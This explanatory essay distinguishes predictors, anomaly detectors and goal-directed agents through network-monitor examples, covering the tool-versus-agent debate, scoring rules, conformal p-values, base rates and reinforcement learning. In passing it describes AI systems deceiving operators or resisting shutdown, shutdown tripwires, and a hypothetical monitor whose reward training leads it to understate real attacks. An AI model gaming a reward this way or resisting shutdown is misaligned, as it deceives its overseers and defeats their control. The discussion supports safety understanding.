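# Passive prediction and anomaly detection versus goal-directed action in AI systems

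## Background: predicting, flagging and acting

Some AI systems estimate what is true or likely. A weather model gives the chance of rain, a medical classifier the chance that a scan contains a tumour, and a fraud filter the chance that someone other than the cardholder made a payment. Other systems choose outputs to bring about particular outcomes. A chess engine picks moves that lead to a win, and a coding agent edits files until the tests pass. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because their worst scenarios, in which a system deceives its operators or resists shutdown, require a system that favours some outcomes over others. A system that only estimates seems to have no reason to deceive anyone. Researchers still disagree about whether this holds for very capable predictors, or for predictors built into larger systems.

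Suppose a company wants software to watch its computer network for intruders. Four versions of this software show where passive prediction and anomaly detection are clearly distinct from goal-directed action, and where the distinction is unclear.

- The scoring monitor reads every event on the network (a login, a file transfer, a connection to an outside server) and writes beside it, in a log, the probability that the event belongs to an attack. It does nothing else.
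- The alerting monitor measures how unusual each event is against the network's past traffic. When the measure passes a threshold, the monitor sends a message to the security analyst on duty, who decides what to do.
- The blocking monitor takes the same probabilities as the scoring monitor and cuts the connection whenever one of them passes a threshold. It asks nobody.
- The investigating monitor is a language model with tools. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the model, calls it again and again and connects its text to the company's systems, so that the model can search logs, run commands, disable accounts and write to staff. Its assignment, in plain English, is to keep intruders out of the customer database.

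The scoring monitor is a predictor, a system that outputs estimates, usually probabilities, of what is or will be true. The alerting monitor is an anomaly detector, a system that scores how unusual an input is and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Because it measures unusualness rather than malice, it may raise an alert for the accounts department's year-end backup but miss a thief who logs in with a stolen password at nine in the morning, like everybody else. The investigating monitor is an agent, a system that selects its outputs for the outcomes it expects them to produce.

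All four have a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat has one too, so a policy alone does not make a system an agent. The condition usually added comes from decision theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a rational agent as one that acts as though it had beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as utilities, and that takes the action with the highest expected utility. Real systems do this only approximately. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much the agent prefers them.

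The blocking monitor shows how a utility function can affect what a program does without being part of it. Suppose an undetected attack has a utility of −99 for the company and cutting off an honest user has a utility of −1. If the probability of an attack is *p*, letting the event pass has an expected utility of −99*p*, and blocking it has −(1 − *p*). Blocking is better when 99*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.01. An engineer can calculate this threshold once and write it into the program. The monitor then behaves as if it compared the harm of a breach with the harm of cutting off an honest user, though it contains no representation of either.

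The two monitors behave differently when circumstances change. An attacker who sends suspicious traffic with forged customer addresses can make the blocking monitor lock out every customer, and it will keep cutting connections because its rule doesn't refer to the result. The investigating monitor could find the complaints in the support inbox and try another way to protect the database. On a strict reading of the definition, the blocking monitor is not an agent, because the engineer chose its rule in advance for the outcomes it would produce, and the program only applies that rule.

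### Direction of fit

Philosophers drew a version of this distinction well before anyone applied it to software. In a 1957 book on intention, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's work.

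Later writers, notably John Searle, call this "direction of fit". A belief should match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Someone who wants the door shut and finds it open has made no mistake, and can go on wanting it shut.

If the scoring monitor gives a harmless login a 0.9 probability of being an attack, and such logins are nearly always harmless, the number is wrong and the engineers fix the model. If the investigating monitor finds the customer database open to the internet, the remedy is to close the port, not to change the monitor's assignment. A pure predictor has only the first direction of fit, that of a belief. An agent needs both that and the direction of fit of a goal, because it can't close the right port without an accurate picture of the network. Any competent agent must therefore include some form of predictor.

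A system that predicts agents need not be an agent itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent whose predictions serve to influence outcomes. For example, a scoring monitor that gives an 80% probability that an intruder will target the backup server next has modelled the intruder's plan, but it would give the same probability whether or not the company wanted the plan to succeed. According to the paper, an honest predictor can even forecast the downstream effects of its own outputs, treating them as further facts about the world.

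Very simple signals are hard to classify as either reports or commands. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the example of the honeybee's dance, which both represents where the nectar is and sends other bees to fetch it. She saw no need to posit a separate belief and desire in the bee. Similarly, when the blocking monitor's single bit changes from 0 to 1, that bit is both the record of an attack and the command to cut the connection. I don't think there is a useful answer to which of the two it really is.

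### Three components of agency

Cases like that need a finer distinction than predictor versus agent. The research organisation LawZero uses three scales. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the same three scales a year earlier and credited the underlying ideas to David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

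Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's outputs favour some states of the world over others. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what the system has learned.

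| Monitor | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Writes a number in a log | None, if its training rewards only accuracy | Narrow: network traffic |
| Alerting | Sends a message to one analyst | None in the program; the company chose the threshold | Narrow |
| Blocking | Cuts connections | Slight: a fixed rule that an engineer chose for its effects | Narrow |
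| Investigating | Runs commands, disables accounts, writes to staff | High while it works on an assignment | Broad: whatever the language model has learned |

Flagging is harder to classify than predicting or acting. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another when all else is equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way, to give high probability to what the data contain, has no such preference, but they argue that a classifier that puts double weight on one class does.

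That preference can be small. If the engineers count every real attack twice when they train the scoring monitor, its best output for an event with true probability *p* becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so an event with a 10% chance of being an attack gets a score of about 18%. The monitor now overestimates the chance of an attack, but training did not select the higher scores for their effects, and anyone who knows the weight can correct them. Calling this a preference about the environment stretches the word, though the example shows that the scale has no clear zero point.

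Where a system falls also depends on how people deploy it. According to LawZero, a predictive language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but scaffolding, training on instructions or reinforcement learning (training by reward) can easily make it goal-directed. The same network could serve as the scoring monitor or, with different code around it, as the investigating monitor.

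Having few affordances and having no goals are separate properties, as two changes to the example show. First, suppose the company stops training the scoring monitor on which events turned out to be attacks, and instead rewards it for weeks in which analysts open few cases. Training will then push the scores down, even for real attacks, because analysts open fewer cases when scores are low. The monitor can still only write a number in a log, but its outputs now favour a state of the world in which few cases are opened. Second, suppose engineers stress-test the network with a script that issues random firewall commands with full administrator rights. The script has enormous affordances and no goal. It may knock the company offline, but it will not work around an engineer who tries to stop it.

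The stress-test script also illustrates the limits of LawZero's claims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers it describes, so eliminating any one would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one substantially reduces the associated risks. Both claims concern systems that pursue something, and neither offers much reassurance about accidents. Fornasiere and colleagues also note, correctly, that a system with no affordances cannot affect the world, but this describes hardly any system worth building. Even a system that only writes scores to a log influences people once analysts act on those scores. LawZero's own design, the Scientist AI, accordingly restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, and *AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a non-agentic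 predictor with any agency placed in an external scaffold.

### Tools, agents and oracles in 2012

Much of the present argument goes back to Holden Karnofsky's review of the Singularity Institute, a small charity (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) concerned about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The institute planned to work out a "Friendly" utility function that such a machine could safely maximise. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of a disastrous outcome from that plan above 90%, even if the designers believed their proof of safety to be airtight, and complained that the institute had neglected an alternative.

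Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. He called this a tool and said that it differed from an agent by one line of instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step after it, they can choose whether to write a tool or an agent. He thought that nearly all existing software allowed this, and that tools should therefore be the default picture of advanced AI.

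He also anticipated the objection that a tool would have to go out and gather data, which is already a kind of acting. His answer was that the tool takes its data as given and, where more would help, outputs a suggestion for collecting it. As for utility functions, one could fit one to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but no such function drives the program. (Explaining a system by the beliefs and desires that would make sense of its behaviour is what philosophers call the intentional stance.)

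Karnofsky's tool is more than a predictor, because it already searches for an action that maximises something. In terms of the four monitors, it would be the investigating monitor without the ability to carry out commands. It would search for the best response to an intrusion and show the analyst "isolate server 12", whereas the agent would isolate the server.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proposal a "planning Oracle" and asked how its seemingly harmless step, "summarise for the user", would be defined mathematically. He thought "just make suggestions" was an English phrase and not yet a design. A route on a map is easy to display, but the reasons behind a chess computer's move are a search tree with billions of branches, and nobody can check by eye that a DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer. The system therefore has to choose among possible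 explanations, and it needs a criterion for choosing. If the criterion is how well the user's beliefs end up matching reality, the system is selecting outputs for their effect on a person's mind. If the criterion is how good the eventual result is, a false explanation that leads the user to a good result scores well.

The objection applies only when a system's choice of wording depends on the wording's predicted effect. It doesn't apply to a program that prints its top five routes in a fixed layout, and Karnofsky had specified something similar. That made his proposal less useful, though, because fixed layouts stop being adequate around the point where plans become superhuman.

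Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of tools. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without human approval, because getting it is often more trouble than it is worth. The blocking monitor exists for the same reason. The essayist Gwern went further and argued that agents would outdo tools in intelligence, efficiency and economic value, a claim that *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisited eleven years later.

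Anomaly detection came up before this exchange, in a 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn wished for "tripwires", automated mechanisms hidden from an advanced AI that would shut it down if its behaviour deviated from expected norms. These would work like the blocking monitor, but would stop an AI instead of an intruder.

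A third proposal at the time was the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even a system this narrow would be considerably difficult to control. The paper's definition restricts what an oracle can do but leaves its goals unspecified. Karnofsky objected to this because the paper seemed to assume that an oracle is an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool had no motivations to contain. An oracle with a goal and a tool without one could give the same answer to the same question, so nobody could tell them apart from that answer alone.

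One argument from the period denies that a system can answer questions without having a goal, which would close the gap between predicting and acting. *Oracle AI*, on the Alignment Forum, reports the argument that very few of the many things a system could believe are correct, so some process must have selected the correct ones, and that process is an optimisation with correct belief as its goal. The premise is sound, and training a predictor is an optimisation. But the conclusion is weakened by direction of fit, the difference between changing beliefs to match the world and changing the world to match a goal. A detective who wants an accurate list of a shopper's purchases also has a goal of sorts, but he reaches it by correcting the list. His role would change only if he started putting margarine in the shopper's basket because he had already written it down.

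## How predictors and anomaly detectors work

Before training, the scoring monitor from the network example is a formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, have arbitrary values. Supervised training sets the weights using the company's past events, each with a known label *y* that is 1 if the event was part of an attack and 0 if it wasn't.

### Training a predictor

A toy version of the monitor uses two features of a login: whether it comes from a new address (1 for yes, 0 for no) and how many wrong passwords came before it. One round of training has four steps.

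1. **Input.** The training program picks a past login, say one from a new address after three wrong passwords. Its features are 1 and 3.
2. **Predicted probability.** The monitor multiplies each feature by its weight and adds a constant. If both weights are 0.5 and the constant is −3, the sum is −3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = −1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any sum *z* into a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives a probability *q* of 0.27.
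3. **Loss.** Logarithmic loss is −ln *q* if the event was an attack and −ln(1 − *q*) if it wasn't. This login was an attack, so the loss is 1.31. For a harmless login it would have been 0.31.
4. **Update.** The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this formula, the change is a small step size times (*y* − *q*) times the feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.57 and 0.72 and the constant −2.93. The same login would now get a probability of 0.45.

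A large neural network has billions of weights and a much longer formula, but engineers train it in essentially the same way, one batch of examples after another. Each update to the weights depends on the features, the label and the monitor's own output, not on what an analyst did after reading a score.

### Why the true probability gives the lowest loss

Many logins look identical to the toy monitor. Let *p* be the share of them that are attacks, and *q* the probability that the monitor reports for each. Its average loss is

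*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. The second derivative, *p*/*q*² + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)², is always positive, so that point is the minimum. If *p* is 0.1, the average loss is 0.325 for reporting 0.1, 0.693 for reporting 0.5, and 0.470 for reporting 0.01.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability, *p*, gives the best expected score. Squared error, (*y* − *q*)², is also proper, because its average has slope 2(*q* − *p*) and is therefore lowest at *q* = *p*. Absolute error is not proper. Its average is *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*, a straight line that is lowest at *q* = 0 whenever *p* is below 0.5. A monitor trained on absolute error would therefore learn to report zero for every login that is probably harmless, including many that an analyst would want to see.

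The derivation shows where the minimum is, but training may not reach it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is calibrated (about 10% of the events it gives a 10% probability happen) and non-strategic. They add that an honest predictor can still be mistaken because it had too little data, a bad starting assumption or too little computing power. The derivation also treats *p* as fixed, an assumption that fails when people react to a forecast in ways that change the event.

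A more ordinary source of error is a change in how common attacks are. Because attacks are rare, engineers often train on a set in which they make up half the examples. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities. In terms of odds, it multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old ones. Suppose the monitor learned from a half-and-half set, and one event in 10,000 on the live network is an attack. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The base odds were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 9,999 on the network, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. The correction assumes that only the frequency of attacks has changed, not what attacks or harmless events look like.

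### Building an anomaly detector from a predictor

All of this requires labelled attacks, and a company may have very few. The alerting monitor doesn't need them because it models only normal traffic.

Suppose a backup server's hourly traffic follows a bell curve with a mean of 200 megabytes and a standard deviation of 50. An engineer fits that curve to a few months of ordinary traffic, which gives a probability density *f*(*x*) for any hourly total *x*. The anomaly score for a new hour is −ln *f*(*x*), the model's logarithmic loss on that observation. This equals a constant plus (*x* − 200)²/(2 × 50²), so an hour with 250 megabytes scores 0.5 above the minimum and an hour with 400 scores 8 above it.

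The engineer then chooses a threshold. If she is willing to accept a false alert in one ordinary hour out of a thousand, she sets it at 5.4 above the minimum, and the monitor raises an alert for totals below about 35 megabytes or above about 365. An hour with 400 megabytes triggers an alert, as does an hour with 10, which might happen if somebody has unplugged a cable.

The same method works for any data to which a model can assign probabilities, including sequences of commands and the internal activations of a language model. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes tests on system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system. The researchers trained detectors on part of a set of recordings of normal activity, mostly from working machines, and measured false alarms on the rest. They then inserted intrusions to see how many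 the detectors caught.

Bayes' rule shows what a detector loses by modelling only normal traffic. Let *g*(*x*) be the density of attacks and π their share of all events. The probability that event *x* is an attack is then

π*g*(*x*) / (π*g*(*x*) + (1 − π)*f*(*x*)).

An anomaly detector estimates only *f*. Ranking events by how unusual they are gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of attack if *g* is flat, meaning that attacks are equally likely to look like anything. Real attacks are not distributed this way. The thief with the stolen password chose nine in the morning because *f* is high then.

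Axelsson describes the resulting trade-off between anomaly detection and signature detection, which compares events with descriptions of known attacks. Anomaly detection may catch new kinds of attack, and misuse of legitimate privileges that no rule covers, but an attacker can gradually train a self-learning detector to treat his activity as normal. Signature detection recognises known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones, and its database needs frequent updates.

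### Other ways to measure unusualness

Many detectors replace the density with something easier to compute. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and rebuilds the event from them. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal events well, so the anomaly score is the difference between an event and its copy, called the reconstruction error. A related method hides one feature at a time and measures how badly a model predicts it from the others.

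An isolation forest, introduced in 2008, detects anomalies without modeling normal events. It builds a tree by picking a feature at random, splitting the data at a random value of that feature, and repeating this until each event is isolated. A login that transfers 50 gigabytes at three in the morning is isolated after a few splits, whereas an ordinary login takes many more. An event's score depends on the average number of splits needed to isolate it across perhaps a hundred trees.

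Conformal p-values are a layer on top of any of these scores. The engineer sets aside *n* normal events, the calibration set, and for each new event calculates

(1 + the number of calibration events that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration events score at least as high as a new event, the new event's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new event is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration events, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 0.5% chance of a p-value that small. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that this holds for any score function. The p-value isn't the probability that the event is harmless. The guarantee also no longer holds if normal traffic changes, for instance because the company opens an office in another time zone.

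*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of detectors, tested 14 methods on 2,446 tabular datasets and ranked them on each dataset by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are real anomalies, recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, and the area summarises precision across all levels of recall. The table shows six of the 14 methods.

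| Detector | Anomaly score | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Output of a pretrained network that receives up to 1,000 normal examples | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Negative log-probability under an ensemble of bell-curve mixtures | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | Error in predicting each feature from the others | 5.22 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the *k*-th closest normal example | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | Fewness of the random splits that isolate the event | 9.56 |
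| NPT-AD | Error in reconstructing hidden features | 11.44 |

EGMM, which uses the backup server's method of scoring by the negative logarithm of a density, nearly took first place, but it is slow. OutFormer's lead warrants some caution because several of the researchers who ran the comparison also built it. Its average rank was 1.34 on the synthetic datasets made from mixtures of bell curves, but 6.76 on datasets where the researchers created anomalies by breaking causal links between features. NPT-AD may be better than its rank suggests, since the team had to limit its settings and training data to keep the computation manageable.

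Isolation forest does much better on ADBench, the older standard collection of datasets. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) ranks it second of 17 methods on 47 of those datasets. Its mean AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal event, was 0.762, against 0.777 for the paper's new method. *RIFT* (2026) also reports slightly better results for isolation forest than for its own new variants on the smaller ADBench datasets. Ding and colleagues suggest that isolation forest does well there because ADBench mostly contains anomalies that resemble random noise and stand out on many features at once. Their tests also used a different measure and trained only on normal examples, but isolation forest wasn't among the top methods in those tests by AUROC either.

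The choice of measure matters a great deal for rare events. On a set of network traffic with denial-of-service attacks, *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs that look close, 0.993 for an autoencoder and 0.964 for isolation forest, but the areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.960 and 0.702. An analyst would notice this second gap because it reflects how many alerts are worth opening.

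Labels still help when a company has them. Ding and colleagues found that a random forest, an ordinary supervised classifier, consistently beat OutFormer on their real-world data. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because they had included only datasets on which a random forest could separate the anomalies.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector on the company's network flags 99% of attack events and 0.1% of harmless ones. The network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. Each day the detector raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,900), so about 9% of its alerts are real.

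Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 9.1% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%. Harmless events outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

Axelsson made this argument in 2000 with even rarer attacks. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusive record, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real. All the anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times his target. Some signature detectors came close to it, but he doubted that their results would hold in real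 use.

Those measurements are about 25 years old, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. The result depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson concedes that someone using a stolen identity may leave traces in many records, and a detector that scores a whole session can combine them. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as successful detections.

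Conformal p-values let engineers control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alerts among all alerts, but they don't remove the difficulty. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of *m* events and flags the events with the *k* smallest if the largest of those *k* p-values is at most *k*/*m* times the desired rate. To raise 110 alerts among a million events with at most 10% of them false, the largest of the 110 p-values must be no higher than 0.000011. With *n* normal events in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the set needs about 91,000 events.

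The p-values all use the same calibration set, so they depend on each other, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the set contains unusually quiet traffic, every p-value that day will tend to be too low. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate despite this dependence. They describe the guarantee as relatively weak because it holds on average over possible calibration sets. They also give a second method with a stronger guarantee for the set the engineer actually has.

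A well-calibrated monitor's scores already account for the base rate. If the monitor distinguished events no better than this detector, it would give each of the 1,099 events a 9% chance of being an attack. The mistake is reading "99% detection" as a 99% chance of attack.

### A threshold from costs

Whether a 9% chance of attack deserves an alert depends on what the two possible errors cost. The calculation behind the blocking monitor's threshold works for any pair of costs. Let *C*(false alarm) be the cost of an alert about a harmless event and *C*(miss) the cost of ignoring an attack. An alert is cheaper on average when (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm) is less than *p* × *C*(miss), which means when

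*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)).

If the loss from a false alarm is 10 and the loss from a miss is 990, the threshold is 10/(10 + 990), or 1%, as it was for the blocking monitor. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the unit can be pounds or hours of work.

By this rule the company should accept its 1,000 false alerts, because they cost 10,000 a day while the 99 true ones avert losses of 98,010. But the formula treats each event separately and assigns every false alarm the same cost. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. If false alerts make the analyst stop reading them all, they also reduce the value of later true alerts, so each false alarm costs more than ten.

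Costs can also vary between events. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent card payment is worth $20 to a bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it isn't. Refusing has a higher expected value than approving when the chance of fraud is above about 15% for a $100 payment, or about 4% for a $1,000 payment. If each payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should approve the $100 payment and refuse the $1,000 one, although both are probably legitimate.

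Costs can be wrong even when the probabilities are right. Elkan criticised the cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data. The table assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing one who would have repaid. He argued that the two costs must be equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money either way. A classifier trained on the applicants' records cannot detect this mistake, because the records don't show how refusing a loan affects the bank's money.

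### Whose preference is it?

The 1% threshold reflects the company's preference. If the company revises the cost of a false alarm to 100, an engineer changes one number and the threshold rises to 100/1,090, or 9.2%. The alerts with a 9.0% chance of being real then fall just below the threshold, though the predicted probabilities don't change. Other people might choose a different threshold. A customer whom the blocking monitor locks out suffers some of the harm from a false alarm and may not care much about the company's losses from a breach.

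Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier itself has a preference if its training gives one class double weight, but not if it uses ordinary logarithmic loss, which they regard as following naturally from making observations. Yet they define preferences over outcomes in the environment, and a class weight seems to express a preference over errors, given what has happened. In an attack detector, for example, the weight can make missing an attack count as worse than raising a false alarm. A preference over outcomes would rank a day without attacks above a day with them, whatever the detector reported.

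Elkan's results give the exact relationship between training weights and decision thresholds. If attacks have weight *w* in training, the best output for an event with true probability *p* is *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*), which passes 0.5 when *p* passes 1/(1 + *w*). Doubling the weight and flagging above 0.5 produces the same decisions as leaving the weights alone and flagging above 1/3. A weight of 99 reproduces the 1% threshold. If the double weight is a preference, so are thresholds of 1/3 and 0.5, the latter of which treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Software often uses 0.5 by default, but *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this is most likely not the best choice for the task at hand.

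A class weight can arise by accident. Elkan notes that duplicating examples is one way to apply a weight, so a logging fault that recorded every attack twice would produce the same classifier as a deliberate double weight, even though it reflected nobody's preference. The faulty classifier's probabilities would be correct for a network where the odds of attack were twice as high. On this network they are wrong and need to be corrected to match the facts, so they have the direction of fit of a belief.

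A more direct test is to add a preference over states of the world to the loss and see how it affects training. Suppose the engineers add a penalty of 1,000 for every attack in the training data, regardless of what the monitor reported. This raises the total loss by the same amount for every setting of the weights, so the slope and the updates don't change, and training produces the same monitor as it would have without the penalty. The double weight does affect training, because it doubles the update for each attack, but it only penalizes errors on attacks more heavily and doesn't reward having fewer attacks.

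This test relies on a fixed record of past events. If the engineers scored the monitor on events that its own reports could influence, the penalty would no longer cancel out. Even unweighted logarithmic loss would then favour some states of the world, since nearly certain or nearly impossible events have a lower expected loss.

So the example from Fornasiere and colleagues doesn't meet their own definition, but they are right that the weight breaks a symmetry. Exchanging the labels "attack" and "harmless" changes the weighted loss but not ordinary logarithmic loss. The weight can also mislead an analyst who doesn't know about it and mistakes the designer's caution for a fact about the network.

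For standard learning methods, Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data, then applying the penalties for errors to the predicted probabilities. He also argues that changing the balance of examples has little effect on some common types of classifier, so weighting them may not have the effect the designer intended.

Bengio and colleagues also separate estimating probabilities from weighing harms in their design for the Scientist AI. The predictor only estimates probabilities, including the probability that releasing an answer will cause a specified harm. A guardrail in the surrounding code calculates how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of that harm. If the odds of harm are 1 to 999 without the answer and 1 to 99 with it, the increase is ln(999/99), or about 2.3. When the increase exceeds a threshold α, the system returns a "no prediction"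 marker instead of the answer. The designers set α outside the predictor, where other people can inspect and debate it.

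## How goal-directed systems are built, and how predictors become agents

A cost threshold lets a program choose between two responses that an engineer has already compared. A planner compares the available actions itself by predicting what each would lead to, then takes the one with the best predicted result.

### Planning

A planner needs a list of actions, a world model and a utility function. The world model is a predictor that gives *P*(*s* | *a*), the probability of outcome *s* if the system takes action *a*. The utility function gives *U*(*s*), the value of that outcome. For each action the planner calculates the expected utility

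Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *U*(*s*),

which adds up the value of every outcome times its probability.

Suppose server 12 is sending an unusual amount of data to an outside address, and the chance of theft is 20%. Losing the data has a utility of −100 and disconnecting the server has a utility of −10. The planner compares three plans.

- Waiting has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−100) = −20.
- Disconnecting the server at once stops any theft and costs 10 in every case, so its expected utility is −10.
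- The planner can also message the server's owner and disconnect only if she doesn't recognise the transfer. If there is a thief, the delay gives him a 30% chance of finishing, so the expected utility is 0.2 × (0.3 × (−100) − 10) = −8.

The planner therefore messages the owner. If the chance of theft were 50%, the totals would be −50, −10 and −20, and the planner would disconnect the server at once. Before it acts, the planner only predicts and does arithmetic, and Karnofsky's tool would do the same.

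As plans get longer, there are soon too many to compare. With 20 possible commands, there are about ten trillion plans of ten commands each, so a planner needs a way to guess which ones to consider. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the next move in recorded games between people, as Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It then played against itself and was trained to win rather than to predict human moves, which raised it from professional to superhuman level.

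### Learning from a record and learning from reward

Supervised training needs a correct answer for every example, and for an intrusion in progress nobody has one. Reinforcement learning needs only a number, the reward, that measures how well things went after the system acted. The two methods change the weights θ as follows:

- Supervised gradient: Δθ = η ∇ ln *q*(*y* | *x*)
- Policy gradient: Δθ = η *R* ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*)

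Here *x* is the input, η is the step size, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase the quantity after it. In the supervised gradient, *y* is the label in a fixed record, and the update makes that label more probable. In the policy gradient, π is the system's policy (no longer the share of attacks), *a* is an output the system itself sampled from that policy, and *R* is the reward that followed. The update makes that output more probable if the reward was positive and less probable if it was negative.

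To raise the average reward, Σ π(*a* | *x*) *R*(*a*), training follows its gradient, Σ *R*(*a*) ∇π(*a* | *x*), which is called the policy gradient. Since ∇π equals π ∇ ln π, this gradient equals Σ π(*a* | *x*) *R*(*a*) ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*), the average of *R* ∇ ln π over the outputs the system produces. A training program can therefore estimate the gradient by letting the system act and recording the rewards, without a model of how actions lead to rewards. Researchers call this method REINFORCE.

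The toy monitor gave a 27% chance of attack to a login from a new address after three wrong passwords. The same formula can control the connection if the monitor blocks such a login with probability *q* = 0.27. The policy update has the same form as the supervised one, with *R*(*a* − *q*) in place of (*y* − *q*), where *R* is the reward and *a* is 1 if the monitor blocked the login and 0 if it let it pass. If the monitor blocks and the reward is 1, the weights move exactly as they would in supervised training if the login were labelled an attack. If it blocks and the reward is −1, for example because a customer complained, the weights move equally far the other way, even if the login really was an attack.

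Averaged over both actions, the policy update is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)(*R*(block) − *R*(pass)), where each *R* is now the average reward after that action, so only the difference between the rewards matters. On a fixed record, a penalty of 1,000 for every attack had no effect. Now suppose the engineers impose a penalty of 1,000 for every breach. Suppose also that one in ten such logins leads to a breach if the monitor lets it pass, and none does if the monitor blocks it. The penalty then adds 100 to the difference, so training pushes the monitor towards blocking and, for the first time, selects its outputs for their effects.

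The finished monitor may still only follow a rule. If its weights stop changing after training, it cuts connections much as the original blocking monitor did, except that its rule came from training instead of from an engineer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, warns against equating reinforcement learning systems with agents that seek reward, because the reward adjusts the weights and the trained system need not represent it. Training by reward therefore makes outputs favour some states of the world, but doesn't guarantee that the system plans.

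YouTube made a similar change when it replaced a recommendation system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used REINFORCE. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk in which the lead researcher said that predictive models ignore the downstream effects of recommendations, while the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". The researcher also called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Like the old system, the new one could only recommend videos.

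### From predicting text to following instructions

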